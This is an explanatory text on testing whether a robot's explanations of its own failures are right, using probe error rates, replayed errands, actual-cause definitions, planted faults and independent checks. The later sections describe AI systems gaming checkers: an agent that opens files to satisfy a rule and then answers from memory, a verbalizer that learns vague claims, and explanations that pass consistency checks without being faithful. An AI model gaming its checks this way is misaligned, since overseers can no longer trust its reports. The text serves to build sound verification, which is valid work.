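The claim about the outline in the coat depends on a probe or verbalizer that reads the detector's activations. Its reading of one image means little unless somebody has measured its errors on images whose content is known. An engineer could start with 100 photographs of people that the detector scored above 0.95 and 100 of empty doorways that it scored below 0.05. The detector's scores confirm that it registered the difference. If the probe or verbalizer indicates a human outline in 90 of the photographs of people and 15 of the empty doorways, it misses 10 per cent of outlines and has a false-alarm rate of 15 per cent.

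A positive reading is also less reliable when outlines are rarer. If one image in ten contains an outline, 1,000 images produce 90 correct reports and 135 false alarms, so only 40 per cent of the reports are right. The error rate could be even higher on images of coats, so the test should include some.

A good score can come from the wrong evidence. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, generated thousands of failures of a simulated robot arm with known causes, and trained classifiers to identify the causes from sensor data. They trust a classifier's score only after three checks:

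- *Shuffle.* If they scramble the labels and retrain the classifier, its accuracy must fall to chance.
- *Transfer.* Accuracy must hold up with camera angles and scenes that the classifier has not seen.
- *Separation.* Training and test examples must come from different simulation runs.

One image classifier identified the cause of placement failures 99.8 per cent of the time, but only 60.5 per cent of the time from new camera angles. One of the planted causes moved the container, and the classifier had learned where the container appeared in the picture. A probe reads activations rather than sensor data, but it is the same kind of program as these classifiers and can take the same shortcuts. For the coffee robot, the transfer check would use photographs from other people's kitchens.

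### Replaying the errand without the coat

A log can't establish what would have happened under different conditions. That requires an intervention, as Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of agent records. With a language model, an investigator can edit the prompt and count how often the behaviour recurs, as in the CHIVE study. With the coffee robot, the engineer hangs the coat and hat on the door again, sends the robot for coffee 30 times, and then removes the suspected causes. The engineer needs repeated runs because small differences in light and position change the detector's score. The engineer should also run the conditions in random order, so that fading daylight or battery wear doesn't affect only one of them.

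The effect is the difference between two failure rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, measured over *n*₁ and *n*₂ runs. An approximate 95 per cent confidence interval is

*p*₁ − *p*₂ ± 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂).

If the robot fails in 24 of 30 runs with the coat and hat (80%) and in 6 of 30 without them (20%), the difference is 60 percentage points, with an interval from 40 to 80. With the same failure rates but only ten runs in each condition, the interval would run from 25 to 95.

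| Condition | Failed errands, out of 30 | Reduction in failures, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Coat and hat on the door | 24 | – |
| Low light corrected | 23 | 3 (−17 to 24) |
| Coat removed, hat left | 22 | 7 (−15 to 28) |
| Coat and hat removed | 6 | 60 (40 to 80) |

The low light probably wasn't the main cause, though 30 runs are too few to rule out a modest effect. The robot's causal claim fails, because without the coat it would probably still have come home with nothing. The hat was enough. The detector scored the coat alone at 0.88 and the image without the coat at 0.85, both above its threshold, which we can set at 0.80.

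The coat still contributed to the failure. *From Concepts to Actual Causes* (Ko, 2026) covers such cases with a definition of "actual cause" from philosophy and computer science. The simplest test is whether the failure would have happened without the suspected cause. The fuller definition also counts a set of factors as the cause if changing the whole set prevents the failure and changing any smaller part of it does not. In the coffee case, that set is the coat and the hat.

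The definition also covers backups that start working only after the investigator removes a cause. In Ko's toy example, a simulated robot drives towards a person two metres away, and its acceleration is

*a* = −2*h*(1 − *s*) + 4 × max(0, 1 − *v*).

Here *h* is a hazard signal, *s* is a suppressor that blocks braking and *v* is the speed in metres per second. Both *h* and *s* equal 1 throughout, so the robot never brakes, and it comes within 0.3 metres of the person after 1.7 seconds. If an investigator sets *s* to 0, the robot brakes, but the second term speeds it up whenever it falls below one metre per second. The two terms balance at half a metre per second, and the robot still gets too close, after 3.3 seconds. An investigator who relied on this simple replay would wrongly conclude that the suppressor was not a cause. Ko also holds the second term at zero, its value in the original run,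 and the robot stays far enough away. The suppressor was therefore a cause, but repairing it alone would not have protected the person.

Ko has not tried the method on a real robot model, which could have millions of internal parts to search for backups. Until that search is practical, investigators can at least label each causal link as observed, supported by an intervention, or hypothesised, as Wang and colleagues do in their study of failed agent runs.

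### Planting the cause in advance

A replay tests one explanation of one failure. To find out how often a robot's explanations are right, engineers can use fault injection, in which they introduce a known fault and check whether the explanation names it. HEXAR's developers did this on a physical robot with faults including obstacles and faulty plans. For the coffee robot, an engineer might hang up a coat, disconnect the door sensor or insert a wrong map. The engineer might also include runs with no planted fault, to check whether the robot reports one anyway.

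Those ordinary runs also help distinguish planted faults from accidents. *Alpha* (2026), which describes a system for planting faults in simulated robot arms, warns that without a matched baseline, an accident such as a slippery block falling from the gripper can look like a planning error. Pathak and Krishna required their robot to succeed in at least 95 per cent of runs without a planted fault, so they could attribute nearly all failures to the planted faults.

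Planted faults also show that an explanation can appear to work while missing much of the cause. In *RoboDx*, Dan (2026) put one or two faults into a simulated robot's software and asked language models to repair it. In one example, one fault made the robot steer back to its route too weakly, and the other removed its speed limit. The robot failed 6 of 21 hidden test drives with the steering fault alone, none with the missing limit alone, and 16 with both. Claude Opus 5.5 corrected the steering but did not restore the limit, and the robot then passed every drive. An explanation that blamed only the steering would also have passed a replay test, although the missing limit had contributed to ten of the failures.

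Opus restored correct driving in 49 of 50 tasks with two faults each, but removed both faults in only 17. Some of the incomplete repairs are excusable, because the instructions asked for minimal repairs and the documentation often didn't give the correct setting. When Dan dropped that request, Opus removed both faults in 24 of 50 tasks.

In another test, the models couldn't see the code and chose the cause from a list, using measurements of the faulty robot. Four models were right in 27 to 38 of 94 tasks. When Dan also gave them the simulator's prediction for every possible cause, they were right in 89 to 94 of the tasks. Their own predictions didn't detectably help. An explainer should therefore run its hypotheses in a simulator where it can, instead of reasoning about what each would lead to.

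In the example with two faults, Opus measured the robot's top speed on a long straight, found it normal and ruled out the missing limit. This was a mistake because another line of code also capped the speed, so the measurement would have been the same whether or not the limit was missing. A test can support or refute a claim only if its result depends on whether the claim is true.

Pathak and Krishna found that six vision-language models, when given only camera images, diagnosed a robot's failures no better than always guessing the most common cause. Four of them did better than that once they also received about ten lines of force readings. The models' answers also depended on the layout of the question. In three of the six combinations of model and failure type tested, moving "cannot be determined" from last to first in the list of options reduced how often the models chose it from 78–100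 per cent to at most 6 per cent.

### Two sources that share a mistake

Suppose two checks are each wrong 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of cases. If their errors always coincide, both are wrong in 20 per cent, and the second check adds nothing. In general, with an error rate *e* and a correlation *r* between the errors,

P(both wrong) = *e*² + *r* × *e*(1 − *e*).

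If two checks of a yes-or-no claim are each wrong 20 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, they agree in 68 per cent of cases, and about 6 per cent of those agreements are wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both checks are wrong in 12 per cent of all cases. If their errors are identical, the checks always agree and are wrong 20 per cent of the time, so their agreement could easily mislead an investigator.

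The coffee robot's log contains "person ahead", and its activations match the pattern for a person. This agreement is no evidence that anybody was there, because both come from one detector processing one image. A laser scanner at ankle height would be a better check, because it could not have mistaken a coat and hat near the top of the door for a person. It might have found no legs in the doorway.

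He and colleagues make it a formal condition that evidence against a planted falsehood counts only if it rests on information the fault did not alter. Zhao and colleagues make a related argument about who writes a record. They cite an experiment in which Dai and colleagues planted 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the log that an agent's software kept about itself exposed none of them, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28. A language-model judge can also share errors with the model that wrote the explanation, especially if they are the same model. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge that their judge came from the same model family as most of the agents in their data.

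### When the log and the activations disagree

Suppose the log contains "person ahead", but the reader describes the activations as "a coat on a door". The checker should resist choosing the more convincing source or asking a language model to merge the two, since merging often added false statements in HEXAR's tests. A better order of work is:

1. Confirm that both refer to the same image and the same version of the detector. A difference of half a second could explain the conflict.
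2. Run the detector again on the saved image. If it again gives 0.90 for "person", the log entry is right about the detector's output.
3. Look up the reader's error rate on similar images. If it often names the object in the picture regardless of what the detector made of it, discard the reading.
4. If both sources hold up, report both. The network may have represented a coat in an early layer and still produced "person" at the end.
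5. If the image or the activations are missing, call the claim undecidable and name the missing record.

A disagreement between the system records and the activations can be the most useful finding. If a hand sensor shows an empty gripper while the activations represent a grasp, the sensor reading establishes that the robot held nothing, and the activations may explain why it carried on as if it did. To confirm that explanation, the engineer would have to change the representation and see whether the robot's behaviour changed too.

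After these checks, the coffee robot's answer might become: "I stopped at 10:41 because my detector reported a person. There was probably nobody there. In tests, a coat and hat on the door usually caused the same failure, and either one alone seems to be enough. My door sensor reported that the dining-room door was shut, so I did not go there." The answer leaves out the claim about an outline because a reader with so many false alarms can't support it.

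### Replays that change too much

The 30 runs cannot repeat the morning exactly, because the sun has moved, the wheels have picked up dust and the coat hangs differently. They therefore estimate how the robot behaves in similar situations, and applying that estimate to 10:41 is still an inference. A simulator can repeat a run exactly, which is why Ko assumes one, but the answer is only as good as the simulator's model of coats, light and cameras.

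Some causes are also hard to remove without changing something else, as when taking down the coat exposes the door behind it. Inside a network, an investigator may set an activation to a value that no camera image could produce. The robot may then avoid the failure only because its controller no longer works properly. Ko therefore requires a value that some real series of observations could produce. Holding a backup fixed can cause a similar problem. In Ko's toy example, the controller would never leave its drive idle while the robot was slowed, and Ko accepts that such unrealistic combinations weaken the verdict. A cause may also lie far in the past. To test "I mistook the coat for a person because my training photographs contained too few coats", engineers would have to retrain the detector, which would change much more than how it recognizes coats.

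### Training against the checker

Developers who have a good checker will be tempted to train with it. Elkoussy and Perez used their rule-checking score as a reward for a small language model, and its accuracy rose by 38 percentage points and its compliance by 17.5 on kinds of task it had not seen. This looks like real improvement, but another of their rules requires every file name or number in an answer to have appeared in a tool's output. An agent trained on that rule could learn to open many files and then answer from memory, which the checker would no longer detect.

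Foutter and colleagues took a similar risk when they trained a driving model to satisfy their critic, Pinocchio. A model can pass Pinocchio's consistency checks with an explanation that matches its path but doesn't describe how it chose that path. The researchers did not measure whether training produced such explanations. Bazzani and Mossing did find that a checker became less useful when their verbalizer learned to satisfy it with vague claims.

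The obvious protection is to keep some checks out of training, as Dan does with test drives that the repairing model never sees. For the coffee robot, the engineers could reserve a set of planted faults and replays for the final test. Even these checks become less reliable if the engineers keep choosing whichever version of the robot scores best on them, so the engineers need to plant new faults from time to time.
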